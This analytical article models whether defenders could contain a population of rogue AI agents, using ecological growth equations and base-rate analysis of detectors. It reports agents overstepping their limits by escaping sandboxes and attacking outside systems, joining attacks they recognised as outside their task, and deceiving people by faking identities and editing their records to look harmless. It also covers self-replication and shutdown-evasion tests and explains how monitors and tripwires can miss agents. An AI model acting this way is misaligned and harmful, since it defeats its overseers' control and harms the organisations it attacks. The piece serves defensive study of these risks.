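# Red Queen Coevolution between AI-Assisted Defenders and Evasive Rogue AI Agents

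## The contest between defenders and AI agents that evade removal

An AI agent is a program built around an AI model, usually a large language model, that takes a series of actions towards a goal with little human help, such as browsing the web, writing and running code, and operating other software. A rogue AI agent is one that acts outside the control of its developer, its operator and any other authorized person. If rogue agents could start copies of themselves on computers across the internet while defenders tried to shut them down, they would form a hunted population. The defenders would be AI companies, firms that rent out computing power, security teams and governments, with AI tools of their own.

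Each side would change in response to the other. Once defenders learned to recognize one kind of agent, the kinds they missed would make up more of those left, and defenders would have to learn to recognize those. Biologists call this coevolution, and since the 1970s they have studied one form of it, mostly in hosts and their parasites, under the name Red Queen. Nobody has confirmed that a hunted population of AI agents exists, so claims about one rest on models, analogies, forecasts, and measurements of agents in tests and of ordinary malicious software.

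The definition of a rogue agent does not depend on its motive or on whether it does harm. Bengio's *How Rogue AIs may Arise*, by contrast, associates loss of control with a system that can act in the world without a human checking its actions, in ways that could be catastrophically harmful. The wider definition is more useful for studying removal, because an agent that does small paid jobs to cover its hosting bill belongs to the population as much as one that attacks a hospital, and may well be harder to find.

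### Which steps have happened

Headlines about "escaped AI" became common in 2026, but they covered very different events. *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* (Sourbut, 2026) separates four types: breaking in, breaking out, full escape and insider infiltration. Breaking in is gaining unauthorized access to someone else's system, by technical means or by trickery, which human criminals and ordinary computer worms do every day. Breaking out, taken literally, is leaving the environment in which an operator has confined the agent. Both happened in July 2026, when agents that OpenAI was testing got out of their sandbox (an isolated test environment) and into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

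Full escape and insider infiltration remain "hypothetical but perhaps nearby", in Sourbut's words. A fully escaped agent would run somewhere its developer could not switch it off, and an infiltrating agent would work against an organization from a trusted position inside it. Defenders would have a population of agents to hunt only after full escape, or something close to it, because there is little to hunt while one company can end every run from its own console. The July agents had not escaped to that extent. They kept going for six days after Hugging Face locked them out, according to ITWeb's *Self-sovereign AI agents*, but they did so on infrastructure that OpenAI controlled, and OpenAI began shutting the runs down once its monitoring flagged them.

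Researchers at the National University of Singapore and Berkeley define a "self-sovereign" agent as one that earns revenue, holds the money in a wallet whose keys it possesses, buys its own computing power, and replicates in order to persist. ITWeb compares the July agents with this definition, and they did none of these things. The article argues that the gap is one of procurement, not research, because payment systems for software, cryptographic wallets and rentable computers already exist. Each of these parts does exist, but it doesn't follow that any present agent could put them together and keep them working for months while people tried to stop it. A population of agents also doesn't need to meet the full definition to survive attempts to remove it, because agents can run on stolen computing power. The July agents ran code on Hugging Face's machines without paying anyone.

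The other incidents of the year are further still from a self-sustaining population. Miner (2026), in *“The AI Escaped” Is Four Different Stories*, compiles public disclosures and sorts the incidents by what failed. The OpenAI agents exploited a hole in their containment. In a second group of cases, the evaluators had left internet access open. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, reviewed 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet and found six, or about one in 23,500, in which it reached the live systems of real organizations. In one of these incidents, Claude published a malicious software package that ran on 15 outside machines within about an hour, but the package did not spread copies of the agent. The remaining categories are coding assistants that wrote files which trusted software outside the sandbox later ran, and a controlled study with decoy systems.

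None of these accounts, the latest dated 30 November 2026, reports a confirmed population of AI agents that sustains itself outside human control. The lack of reports is weaker evidence than usual that none exists, since agents good at evading removal would also be good at staying out of the news. But so far, suspicions have gone further than the evidence supports. When failures hit Microsoft, the US Federal Aviation Administration, United Airlines and JPMorgan Chase in November, Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin said on television that a technology contact of his believed "SI", or superintelligence, could be responsible. Mullin himself was 98 per cent certain that the failures were not cyberattacks. IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* reported that the explanations that emerged were a router installation at the aviation agency, a software bug at JPMorgan Chase and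 a shortage of network capacity at Microsoft.

### What it means to keep pace

Defenders keep pace if they hold the rogue agent population's net growth at or below zero while both sides adapt. Net growth is the rate at which agents add new members minus the removal rate, the fraction of active agents lost per unit of time through detection, shutdown or loss of resources.

Because both sides adapt, a removal rate measured at one moment is weak evidence of who is keeping pace. Suppose new copies add 8 per cent to the agent population each day and defenders remove 10 per cent. The population shrinks by 2 per cent a day, and the defenders appear to be winning. After a few weeks, most of the surviving agents are of kinds that the detectors tend to miss, and the removal rate drops to 6 per cent. The population now grows by 2 per cent a day and doubles in about five weeks, although the defenders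 are working as hard as before. If they then build a better detector, the population may start shrinking again. Judging who is keeping pace therefore requires knowing how fast the removal rate falls when the defenders stop adapting, and how fast they can restore it.

Two outcomes count as keeping pace. One is eradication, in which net growth stays below zero until no active agents are left. The other is an endemic level, a roughly constant population size at which new agents replace those removed. Public health makes the same distinction. Vaccination campaigns eradicated smallpox, but most infectious diseases keep circulating at levels that health services hold down but never bring to zero.

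Smallpox was a favourable case for eradication because the virus had no animal host from which it could return to people. Rogue agents would have something like such a host in open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone with enough computing power can download and run. Deleting every active agent would not remove the downloaded copies, and another breakout from a laboratory could also introduce new agents. Defenders might therefore eradicate a lineage (agents linked by descent, which pass on traits through weights, code, instructions or stored notes) and still face new ones. Full eradication would require closing these sources as well.

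The endemic outcome could involve a small or large standing population, since fifty agents and five million agents can both have zero net growth. Sourbut's description of ordinary cybercrime suggests what living with such a population would be like. He says cybercrime costs trillions of dollars a year worldwide but considers it largely manageable, because much of defense consists of finding vulnerabilities as soon as attackers do and patching them. However, while a company like Google can shore up its systems, schools, hospitals and water utilities can take years to do so, according to ETV Bharat's *Worries About An AI Internet Takeover Gain New Urgency Among Doomsday Scenarios* (2026). If agents could survive in such places, the population would persist even if defenders removed agents quickly everywhere else.

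### Where the Red Queen comes from

In Lewis Carroll's *Through the Looking-Glass*, Alice runs with the Red Queen until she is out of breath, then finds that they are still under the tree where they started. The Queen explains that in her country "it takes all the running you can do, to keep in the same place".

The evolutionary biologist Leigh Van Valen borrowed the Red Queen scene in 1973, in a paper titled *A New Evolutionary Law*. He had compiled data on how long groups of related organisms, such as genera and families, lasted in the fossil record, and plotted the number still surviving against their age on a logarithmic scale. The points fell close to a straight line. A straight line on such a plot means that a group's risk of extinction does not depend on its age. If *S*₀ groups start out and the extinction rate *μ* is constant, then *S*(*t*) = *S*₀e^(−*μt*) of them remain after a time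 *t*. On this reading, a genus that had already lasted twenty million years was no safer than a new one. That is odd if natural selection keeps improving organisms, since older lineages should then be harder to kill off. Van Valen's explanation was that every species' improvement makes life worse for its competitors, predators or prey, which adapt in turn, so no species keeps its advantage. Palaeontologists still argue over how constant extinction rates are, but the Red Queen name is still used.

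Biologists now use the term "Red Queen" in a broad and a narrow sense. The broad sense is close to Van Valen's explanation that organisms must keep evolving just to maintain their relative fitness as their environment changes. *Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, 2026) uses this sense in a study where language models evolve competing computer programs. The narrow sense covers only fluctuating selection, where each side adapts to the types currently common on the other side and becomes less effective against older ones. Here, "Red Queen dynamics" has the broad meaning of continuing reciprocal adaptation in which neither side gains a lasting advantage. In arms-race dynamics, by contrast, both sides accumulate improvements and later forms beat earlier ones.

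Van Valen's law suggests a pattern to look for if there were ever a population of AI agents that defenders were trying to remove. If Red Queen dynamics held, a lineage that had survived for a year would run about the same risk of removal in the following month as one that had just appeared. A risk that fell steadily with age would suggest that old lineages had acquired an advantage the defenders could not cancel. This is an analogy with fossils, and nobody has data of this kind on AI agents.

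Red Queen dynamics describe how defenders and rogue agents adapt to each other, not whether defenders are keeping pace with the number of agents. Both sides could keep adapting without either gaining an advantage while the rogue population stays at a size no one would tolerate.

### The dispute over a near-term threat

The best-known warning comes from Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he considers a swarm of agents as misaligned as the one that attacked Hugging Face but more capable. He worries that within 6 to 12 months of September 2026, such a swarm could, if its misalignment went uncorrected, take over "the entire internet with a persistent botnet" and cause perhaps hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A botnet is a network of hijacked computers under common control. Amodei doesn't estimate how fast the swarm would spread or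 how fast defenders would remove it. His *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) adds that AI systems, pointed in the right direction, are likely to be among the best tools against AI that others build carelessly or use maliciously.

*Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet* (Sabin, 2026) reports that security specialists were divided over the threat from malicious swarms of AI agents. Greg Notch of the security firm Expel called the idea "far-fetched" and complained that such scenarios leave out the steps from concept to reality. Numa Dhamani of iVerify thought taking over the whole internet would be nearly impossible, and expensive, because it runs on so many different networks and technologies. But Rahul Madduluri of Doppel said that persistent swarms could already do many billions of dollars of damage, since they would need to compromise only a few widely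 used software providers.

Dhamani raises a good objection to the scale of what Amodei describes, but it has less force against a population of hunted agents, which only has to replace its losses, not take over anything. The variety of networks that would hinder a takeover might even help these agents by giving them more kinds of places to survive.

Commentators also disagree about the word "rogue". Vishal Misra, a professor of computing at Columbia University, holds that the OpenAI agents "did exactly what they were trained to do" in sandboxes with extremely lax security, and that they communicated because they were rewarded for it. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade of the security firm SentinelOne, who sits on OpenAI's Frontier Risk Council, attributes the Hugging Face hack to negligence, not to a super-capable AI going rogue. ETV Bharat reports both views. In *Going rogue*, Haggstrom calls the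 same incident the clearest warning shot so far that AI is approaching catastrophically dangerous levels of agency and raw intelligence. The Indian Express' *How ‘rogue’ AI agents became a ‘warning shot’ about humans losing control* observes that commentators first discussed this behavior as agents finding ways around safeguards, and only later cited it as evidence that capable systems may become hard to control.

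Misra and Guerrero-Saade make a strong case that the incidents began with lax security. Anthropic told Claude in an evaluation prompt that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration gave it access. Lax security does not explain everything that followed, however. Miner notes that in one of the Anthropic incidents, Claude eventually recognized that the system it was attacking was real and did not stop. According to ITWeb, some of the OpenAI agents stated that the attack was outside their assigned task but joined it anyway. Training and rewards can explain all of this without supposing that the agents had an agenda of their own, but that would not make the agents any easier to remove. The cause matters mainly for how many new agents escape. If the cause is careless containment, better sandboxes would reduce the number of breakouts but would do nothing about agents already running elsewhere.

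The measurable disagreement between the two camps is about computing power. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of new technologies, told ETV Bharat that an agent might run itself on a cloud provider's hardware, either by paying for the service or by hiding among an unsuspecting customer's workloads. Its developer could then no longer unplug it, and it could spread by hacking more machines or finding money. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, responds in the same article that the most capable models need massive data centers to run, and that very little infrastructure in the world could host them. He would find the fears more realistic if there were evidence that a model could replicate itself on other systems, which self-replication tests examine.

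Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, a security training organization, makes a similar point about costs in Sabin's article. An ordinary botnet runs on hijacked devices at almost no cost, whereas an AI swarm needs models and the computing power to run them. Lee calls this dependence a leash that defenders never had on a botnet. If the swarm uses a commercial model, the provider can watch its activity and cut it off. With an open-weight model, no model provider can do that, but someone still has to supply the computing power.

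Rogue agents are probably most limited in where they can run if they depend on the largest models, and less limited if they use smaller open-weight ones, which run on far more machines. Anthropic has already seen malicious human users switch to open models after running into Claude's safeguards. A rogue agent that switched from a frontier model to one it could run almost anywhere would usually lose some of the skill it needed to break into new machines and stay hidden on them.

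## When a hunted population grows and when it shrinks

Crawley and Tanaka (2026), in *Ecology of AI Agents*, use a small mathematical model borrowed from ecology to break net growth into its parts. They count active AI systems that can help add further systems. They exclude model weights stored on a disk and hijacked machines with nothing running on them, and they count a controller and its sub-agents as one. Agents can add to their number by starting a model on stolen computing power, or by recruiting AI systems that are already running, as happened in the attack on Hugging Face.

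### The growth equation

In the simplest version of the model, each agent works alone and makes one attempt to add others in each interval of time, such as a day. Growth then depends on three quantities:

- *q*, the probability that an attempt succeeds;
- κ (kappa), the average number of agents that a successful attempt adds;
- μ (mu), the removal rate per interval.

A population of *N* agents gains κ*qN* agents per interval and loses μ*N*, so its net growth per agent is κ*q* − μ. Setting this to zero gives the critical success rate:

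*q*_crit = μ/κ

The population grows if *q* is above this value and shrinks if it is below. The population's size does not affect which happens, because doubling the number of agents doubles both the gains and the losses.

In a hypothetical example, each agent makes one attempt a day, a successful attempt adds two agents on average, and the population loses 20 per cent of its agents a day. If 5 per cent of attempts succeed, new agents add 10 per cent a day, so the population shrinks overall by about 10 per cent a day and halves in about a week. If 10 per cent succeed, it holds steady. If 15 per cent succeed, it grows by about 10 per cent a day, even though 85 per cent of attempts fail. At that rate it doubles in about a week, and a hundred agents become a hundred thousand in about ten weeks.

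Defenders can act on any of the three quantities. When the success rate is 15 per cent, they could stop the growth by raising daily losses from 20 to 30 per cent. They could instead hold the number of agents added per success to 1.33, perhaps by limiting how much computing power a new cloud account can rent, or patch enough machines to bring the success rate back to 10 per cent. Better models could help agents raise *q* and defenders raise μ, which depends heavily on how well defenders can detect agents.

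The equation describes averages, and a small population can die out by chance even when conditions favour growth. In the growing case, if each success adds exactly two agents and agents succeed or disappear independently, a single escaped agent's lineage dies out about three times in four. Ten such lineages all die out only about 6 per cent of the time. Defenders who remove a few agents soon after an escape may therefore prevent a population that they would later struggle to shrink.

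### How collaboration creates a critical size

Agents may do better together than alone. The agents that attacked Hugging Face shared what they learned about vulnerabilities on a message board they had set up. Crawley and Tanaka model cooperation as a joint attempt whose chance of success, *p*(*N*), rises with the number of agents taking part, *N*. Net growth per agent becomes κ*p*(*N*) − μ. The break-even success rate is still μ/κ, but a population can now reach it by getting larger, even if no agent becomes more capable.

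In ecology, a population with a strong Allee effect shrinks when it is below a critical size and grows when it is above it. The effect is named after Warder Clyde Allee, who reported with Edith Bowen in 1932 that goldfish in a group survived longer than a goldfish alone.

The critical size depends on how quickly success improves with numbers. Crawley and Tanaka picture an attempt as a search through a branching tree of possible actions. They assume that searching a little deeper solves a constant fraction of the cases that still fail, and that the work needed grows exponentially with depth. They also assume that *N* agents can divide the search and pool their discoveries, so that together they do *N* times the work of one. The chance of failure then falls as a power of the population size:

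1 − *p*(*N*) = (1 − *p*_ref) × (*N*/*N*_ref)^(−β)

Here *p*_ref is the success rate at some reference size *N*_ref, and β is the "collaboration gain". Doubling the population multiplies the chance of failure by 2^(−β). Setting *p*(*N*) equal to μ/κ and solving for *N* gives the critical size:

*N*_crit = *N*_ref × [(1 − *p*_ref)/(1 − μ/κ)]^(1/β)

In the paper's worked case, a laboratory tests groups of up to 16 agents and finds a success rate of 10 per cent, when breaking even requires 20 per cent. The collaboration gain is only 0.035, so each doubling of the population lowers the failure rate by about 2.4 per cent of its value. Even so, the population starts to grow at about 463 agents, although the laboratory would conclude from its tests that the agents could not sustain themselves.

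The figure of 463 is an illustration and would make a poor safety limit, because the formula is very sensitive to its inputs. If defenders removed agents fast enough to raise the break-even point from 20 to 30 per cent, the critical size would rise to about 21,000 agents. If removal slowed and the break-even point fell to 15 per cent, the critical size would drop to about 82. Where collaboration works this way, a moderate improvement in removal gives defenders a large margin, which a moderate lapse can erase. Defenders would only have to push the population below the critical size and keep removing agents at the same rate while it dwindled, so they would not need to find every agent.

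Evidence on the size of β is thin. OpenAI published results for groups of 1, 4 and 16 agents on SEC-Bench Pro, which tests whether agents can produce a working exploit for a known software flaw. Crawley and Tanaka fitted their curve to these results and got values between 0.025 and 0.069, depending on how much reasoning the model was set to do. In the worked case, that range would put the critical size between about 90 and 1,800 agents. Each fit rests on three data points, and writing an exploit is only part of what an agent must do to add another agent. OpenAI has already run about 10,000 agents at once on a mathematics problem, hundreds of times more than in the published cybersecurity results. The paper recommends "population pacing", in which laboratories enlarge groups gradually in controlled settings and re-estimate the critical size for each new model.

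### How the result depends on the assumptions

The most doubtful assumption is that the population loses the same fraction of agents whatever its size. A larger population may be easier to notice and so lose a larger fraction. In the example where 15 per cent of attempts succeed, growth would stop once losses reached 30 per cent a day, and the population would settle at an endemic level.

The share of agents removed could also fall as the population grows, if defenders become overwhelmed. Suppose investigators can shut down at most 100 agents a day. That is 20 per cent of a population of 500, but only 10 per cent of a population of 1,000. If the population grows by 10 per cent a day before removals, any population above 1,000 will keep growing, even though the agents do not collaborate. The model holds the mix of agents fixed, so it also leaves out the fall in the removal rate as hard-to-find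 agents become more common.

The model also assumes that vulnerable machines, stolen credentials and computing power never run short. Agents would presumably use the easiest targets first, and each later success would add fewer agents. In the growing example, the population would level off when κ had fallen from 2 to 1.33. The unchecked growth that Crawley and Tanaka predict above the critical size therefore lasts only while resources are plentiful. Scarcity limits the population's eventual size but does little to stop a small population from starting to grow.

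Another assumption is that a successful joint attempt adds agents in proportion to the population's size. This is reasonable if the group finds a flaw shared by many machines, because its members can then exploit it in parallel, but less so if the group breaks into one data center with a fixed amount of hardware. If each success makes room for at most 100 more agents, a population that loses 20 per cent of its members per interval can't stay above 500, because at that size it loses 100 agents per interval.

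Finally, agents may not pool their work as efficiently as the main model supposes. The paper recalculates its worked case for several kinds of inefficiency:

- If useful work grows more slowly than the population (as *N*^0.72), the critical size rises from 463 to about 1,714.
- If useful work levels off, perhaps because every discovery has to pass through one coordinator, the critical size is about 550. With a collaboration gain below about 0.026, no population of any size grows.
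- If large groups get in each other's way, so that useful work eventually falls, the population grows only between about 761 and 2,610 agents. A population that started within this range would settle near the upper end.

The last of these would comfort defenders most, but agents could escape the congestion by splitting into separate groups.

### How new escapes sustain a shrinking population

So far, every new agent has come from agents already in the population. Cadotte (2026), in *Evolutionary AI Control*, a preprint by an independent researcher, adds a supply from outside. He borrows the source–sink model from ecology, in which one population keeps sending members into another that would die out by itself. The source here is the population of authorized agents, some of which escape or make unauthorized copies, and the sink is the population of rogue agents. If *U* is the number of rogue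 agents, *b* the fraction that would be left a day later without new arrivals, and *F* the number of arrivals per day, then:

*U*(*t* + 1) = *bU*(*t*) + *F*

When *b* is below 1 and *F* is constant, *U* approaches *F*/(1 − *b*). The shrinking population in the earlier example declines by 10 per cent a day, so *b* = 0.9. If five new agents arrive each day, the population settles at 5/0.1 = 50 agents, whatever its starting size. Starting from nothing, it reaches 45 in about three weeks. Defenders cannot bring the population to zero by removal alone, but they can halve the endemic level either by halving the number of escapes or by doubling the rate of decline to 20 per cent a day.

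The result is worse for defenders if the supply grows. Companies are deploying more agents, and if a constant share of them escaped, the number of escapes would rise at the same rate. If escapes increased by 1 per cent a day, the rogue population would eventually also grow by 1 per cent a day, even though every lineage in it was dying out. Removing agents faster would make the population smaller but wouldn't change that growth rate. To stop the growth, defenders would have to prevent enough escapes that their number no longer rose.

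Supply and collaboration are more dangerous together, though neither paper combines the two models. The population in the earlier example loses 20 per cent of its agents a day and adds two per success. If its 5 per cent success rate applies to a group of 16 and the collaboration gain is 0.035, the critical size is 75 agents. Below that size, the population's net loss is never more than about 1.8 agents a day. Five arrivals a day would therefore carry it past 50 agents, where it would settle without collaboration, and then past 75, after which it would grow without any more arrivals.

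Cadotte also proves that two lineages that would each die out alone can grow together if each helps the other reproduce. In another example, two controls that each eliminate a population when used alone make it double every generation when defenders alternate between them. These are mathematical constructions, and real agents may never behave this way. But they show that measuring the removal rate for one lineage, or under one defense, may not be enough to predict what a mixed population will do.

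### What tests show about the growth term

None of these models contains a measured value of *q* or κ for agents in the wild, but researchers have tested parts of the process. *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2025) found that 11 of 32 AI systems, when given access to the target device, could start a working copy of themselves in at least some of ten trials. In the same year, Black, Stickland and colleagues tested five leading AI models on the separate skills that replication requires, including obtaining resources and persisting on new machines. The models succeeded on many of these tasks, but the researchers judged that they did not pose a credible threat of self-replication.

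In May 2026, the research group Palisade tested breaking in and copying together (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026, *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*). It told an agent on one server to break into another, which ran a web application with one easily exploited flaw. The agent then had to install a language model there, along with the software that lets the model act as an agent. An attempt succeeded if the new copy answered requests. Open-weight Qwen models copied themselves. Claude and GPT models, whose weights are private, installed a Qwen model instead, so their results measure skill at the task but not strict self-replication.

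| Model | Success rate, excluding refusals | Success rate, counting refusals as failures |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 0 of 25 (0%) | 0 of 26 (0%) |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 9 of 47 (19%) | 9 of 124 (7%) |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 4 of 31 (13%) | 4 of 31 (13%) |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 16 of 48 (33%) | 16 of 59 (27%) |
| Claude Opus 4 | 2 of 36 (6%) | 2 of 36 (6%) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6 of 37 (16%) | 6 of 43 (14%) |
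| Claude Opus 4.6 | 29 of 36 (81%) | 29 of 40 (72%) |
| GPT-5 | 0 of 47 (0%) | 0 of 50 (0%) |
| GPT-5.1 | 0 of 85 (0%) | 0 of 127 (0%) |
| GPT-5.4 | 12 of 36 (33%) | 12 of 82 (15%) |

Success rose from 6 to 81 per cent in the nine months between the releases of Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 and Opus 4.6 in February 2026. Which column matters more depends on whether the agents refuse. A refusal adds no agents to a population, but Air and colleagues point out that people can fine-tune open-weight models to stop refusing.

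A population can sustain itself only if its copies can also copy themselves. The team saved successful copies of Qwen3.5-122B-A10B and had them attack new servers with different flaws. Excluding refusals, 9 per cent of attempts to replicate from the second machine succeeded, as did 6 per cent of those from the third. The copies were no worse at breaking in, and did so in more than 90 per cent of attempts. Most failures came later, when the agent was handing over to a sub-agent, moving about 119 gigabytes of model weights or getting the model to run. In a separate demonstration, Qwen3.6-27B copied itself in sequence from a machine in Canada to others in the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours and 41 minutes, without human help.

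In the growth equation, κ was 1 because each success added one agent, and μ was zero because nobody was removing agents. At 30 to 60 minutes per copy, even a 6 per cent success rate would double a population in about half a day if every agent kept trying and always had a suitable target. Nobody has reported anything like this outside a laboratory. The test supplied the target's address, and Air and colleagues think that finding exploitable servers with powerful enough graphics processors is probably the main bottleneck in the wild. The servers also lacked firewalls, intrusion detection and other ordinary defenses, and stored login details where real applications rarely keep them. These conditions made the measured success rates higher than an agent would achieve against real networks. However, the team did not fine-tune any model for the task, and doing so might have raised the rates.

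*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports a test at Shanghai AI Laboratory of how agents respond when a process is already shutting them down. Each agent ran as a service on a computer cluster and was told to keep the service available. An automated process kept shutting down instances of the service. The agent could start more instances in the same group, where they would also be shut down, or set up a separate group that the process did not touch. Of 21 model variants, 14 never completed the move to a separate group. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the highest success rate, at 70 per cent, followed by DeepSeek-V3 at 50 per cent.

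Many of the agents that failed were good at making copies. Mistral Small 3.1 started new instances in every run but never moved to safety, so the process kept removing its copies. Counting copies alone would have greatly overstated these agents' ability to survive. The test is weak evidence about intrusion, however, because the agents already had permission to create new groups and their instructions gave them a reason to. The models also dated from 2024 to mid-2025, before the large improvement that Air and colleagues measured.

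The hardware bottleneck would matter less if agents could run on cheap household devices. In experiments published on 12 October 2026, Anthropic found that models with fewer than 30 billion parameters could complete many of the steps of replication on such devices but struggled with the whole sequence. GLM-5.2 and stronger models managed the whole sequence in simplified tests, according to The Straits Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres*. But the stronger models needed separate computing infrastructure, and the tests made it easier to gain access to devices. Qazinform's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI* quotes the researchers as writing, "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator." Anthropic roughly projected that small models could replicate autonomously by the end of 2026 if they kept improving at their historical rate.

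One of Anthropic's demonstrations ran a single model across 15 Android TV boxes. An agent that needs 15 boxes has to capture all of them before it counts as one new member of the population, which lowers κ. Such an agent may also be fragile. If defenders cleaned 2 per cent of the boxes each day, and agents had no spares and stopped when they lost any one box, about 26 per cent of them would stop each day. Anthropic expects replication on such devices to be slow. CoinGape's *Anthropic Warns Small AI Models May Soon Be Capable of Self-Replication* reports its estimate that the number of devices would take days to double. A population that doubled every three days without removals would shrink if defenders removed more than about 23 per cent of it a day.

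Geo News' *Anthropic warns rogue AI could hijack internet, become impossible to shut down* (2026) reports two outside experts' differing views on how much the experiments mean. Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, saw "more than a hint of vendor exaggeration" and did not consider running a small model on cheap televisions a security crisis. Jessica Ji of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology thought the scenario reasonable to consider but warned against treating it as a prediction. Martin is right that running a model on a device falls far short of spreading to it against resistance. But the success rates in the Palisade study rose so fast that test results from even a few months earlier are a poor guide to what agents can do now.

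These tests give some evidence of how often agents can make copies, but the larger gap concerns μ, because nobody has measured how quickly defenders would remove a population of agents. Air and colleagues cite a median of ten days for companies to detect an intrusion. If agents faced the same chance of detection every day and were removed as soon as they were detected, the population would lose about 7 per cent of its agents a day.

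## How defenders find agents, and what limits them

Before a detected agent can be removed, someone has to work out what the alert means, and someone with the power to shut something down has to decide that the alert justifies it. The people who interpret alerts and the people who can act on them may work for different organizations. Slow decisions lower the removal rate, just as poor detectors do.

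### What defenders can observe

An agent needs a computer to run on, and to achieve much it must also log in to other systems, exchange data and obtain resources. These activities leave traces, but no single defender sees them all. A cloud provider can see how much processing power each customer uses, but a rogue agent's graphics processors look about as busy as those of a company running a chatbot. Services that check passwords and access keys can notice when someone uses a key from an unfamiliar place. Network operators can see which machines exchange data and how much, but encryption usually hides the content. Banks, card companies and cryptocurrency exchanges see payments.

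Several of these signals appear in OpenAI's technical report on the July attack on Hugging Face. The company's security tools raised an alert in June over a port sweep, in which a program tries the same network port on many machines, and another in July over unusual use of internal access rights. The agents also revealed themselves by overloading a software server until it failed. They left no payment records because they bought nothing. An agent that rented its own computers would leave such records, but a hosting company has little reason to investigate a customer who pays on time.

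Model developers can also read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it acts. OpenAI says its current system for monitoring this text would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This probably overstates how well the system would detect a new attack, because the company expanded it after this one and already knew what to look for. Defenders can read this reasoning only on servers they control, so they would lose one of their best sources of evidence if an agent escaped and ran an open-weight model on stolen hardware.

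The people an agent deals with sometimes stop it. In a test by the UK AI Security Institute, an agent running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 created fake identities and pressed a volunteer maintainer of a real software project to approve malicious code. The volunteer rejected it. The institute had no purpose-built system to monitor the test live, and learned of the problem when its general monitoring detected unusual network traffic, as Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports. When someone challenged the agent, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered returning under a new identity.

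### Why most alerts would be false alarms

A classifier scores how closely the traces of a workload (a program or set of programs that a customer runs) resemble those of known rogue agents, and raises an alert if the score passes a threshold. Lowering the threshold increases both the sensitivity, which is the fraction of rogue workloads that set off an alert, and the false-alarm rate, which is the fraction of innocent workloads that do.

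Suppose a cloud provider runs 10 million workloads, of which 100 are rogue, and its detector has a sensitivity of 95 per cent and a false-alarm rate of 0.1 per cent. The detector flags 95 of the rogue workloads. It also flags 0.1 per cent of the other 9,999,900, which is about 10,000. Fewer than one alert in a hundred is therefore true, although the detector is right about 99.9 per cent of all workloads. If *s* is the sensitivity, *f* the false-alarm rate and π the fraction of workloads that are rogue, the share of alerts that are true is:

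*s*π / [*s*π + *f*(1 − π)]

Statisticians call this the base-rate problem because the answer depends heavily on π, the base rate. At half an hour per alert, checking every alert in the example would take about 5,000 hours, or some 630 eight-hour shifts. A detector that missed nothing would add only five true alerts. To make half the alerts true, the provider would have to cut the false-alarm rate about a hundredfold, to roughly one in 100,000.

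Adding a second test is usually an easier way to reduce false alerts. If it passes 90 per cent of the true alerts and only 1 per cent of the false ones, about 86 true and 100 false alerts remain, which a small team could check by hand. This works only if the second test uses different evidence. If both tests respond to heavy processor use at night, the innocent customers who set off the first will set off the second too.

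Defenders can also lay traps that ordinary customers would never touch. OpenAI is adding what it calls deception-based tripwires to its research systems. A common tripwire is a fake access key left where an intruder would find it. No legitimate program has a reason to use the key, so very few alerts are false. However, an agent that never looks for keys will not trigger an alert.

AI could make checking alarms much cheaper, though the one large investigation so far was expensive. For *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) used roughly $400,000 worth of AI services to study the July attack. Their main material was about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning and more than 70,000 messages and files, so the cost was about $300 per transcript. Sorting false alarms from true ones should take far less work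 per case than reconstructing an attack. But the team found the AI agents that did most of its analysis "often-unreliable", and a cheap investigator that often makes mistakes would have its own false-alarm rate.

The base-rate problem is worst when the rogue population is small. If 100,000 of the 10 million workloads were rogue, nine in ten of the same detector's alerts would be correct, but if only ten were rogue, about one in a thousand would be. Defenders would therefore find the fewest agents per hour of investigation just after an escape, when removing a few can still prevent a population from forming. The same would be true at the end of an eradication campaign, so a provider might reasonably stop looking before the last agents were gone.

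Inside an AI laboratory, a much larger share of alerts can be true because the base rate can be higher. Wijk and colleagues report that the tests behind the July attack launched tens of thousands of agents, roughly 1,200 of which used an unauthorized message board. At that base rate of at least 1 per cent, more than nine in ten of the example detector's alerts would be true.

### How repeated searches wear a population down

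A detector that misses most agents each day can still find nearly all of them eventually, because the surviving agents have to escape detection again the next day. If defenders remove 20 per cent of the remaining agents each day, an agent has an 80 per cent chance of lasting one day and about a 0.12 per cent chance (0.8³⁰) of lasting 30 days. It lasts five days on average.

Having many copies helps the agents, however. If each copy has a 20 per cent chance of being removed each day, about one of 1,000 independent copies would still be running after 30 days, and the chance that at least one survives is 71 per cent. If the survivor could copy itself, defenders would have to start again. Raising the daily removal rate to 28 per cent would reduce the chance that any copy lasts 30 days to about 5 per cent.

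These figures assume that defenders find each copy separately. But copies of one agent often share features such as their code, a payment account or a server that gives them instructions. Suppose defenders have a 20 per cent chance each day of discovering a shared feature that lets them remove every copy. The lineage then has a 0.12 per cent chance of lasting 30 days, however many copies it has.

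Shared traits can also protect every copy. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that the thousand agents all hide in a way no detector recognizes, and that otherwise defenders remove them independently at 20 per cent a day. The average number of survivors after 30 days rises from about one to about 100, because one time in ten all thousand are still running. Defenders who looked only at the average daily removal rate in past outbreaks could easily miss this risk, because it would not appear in most of them.

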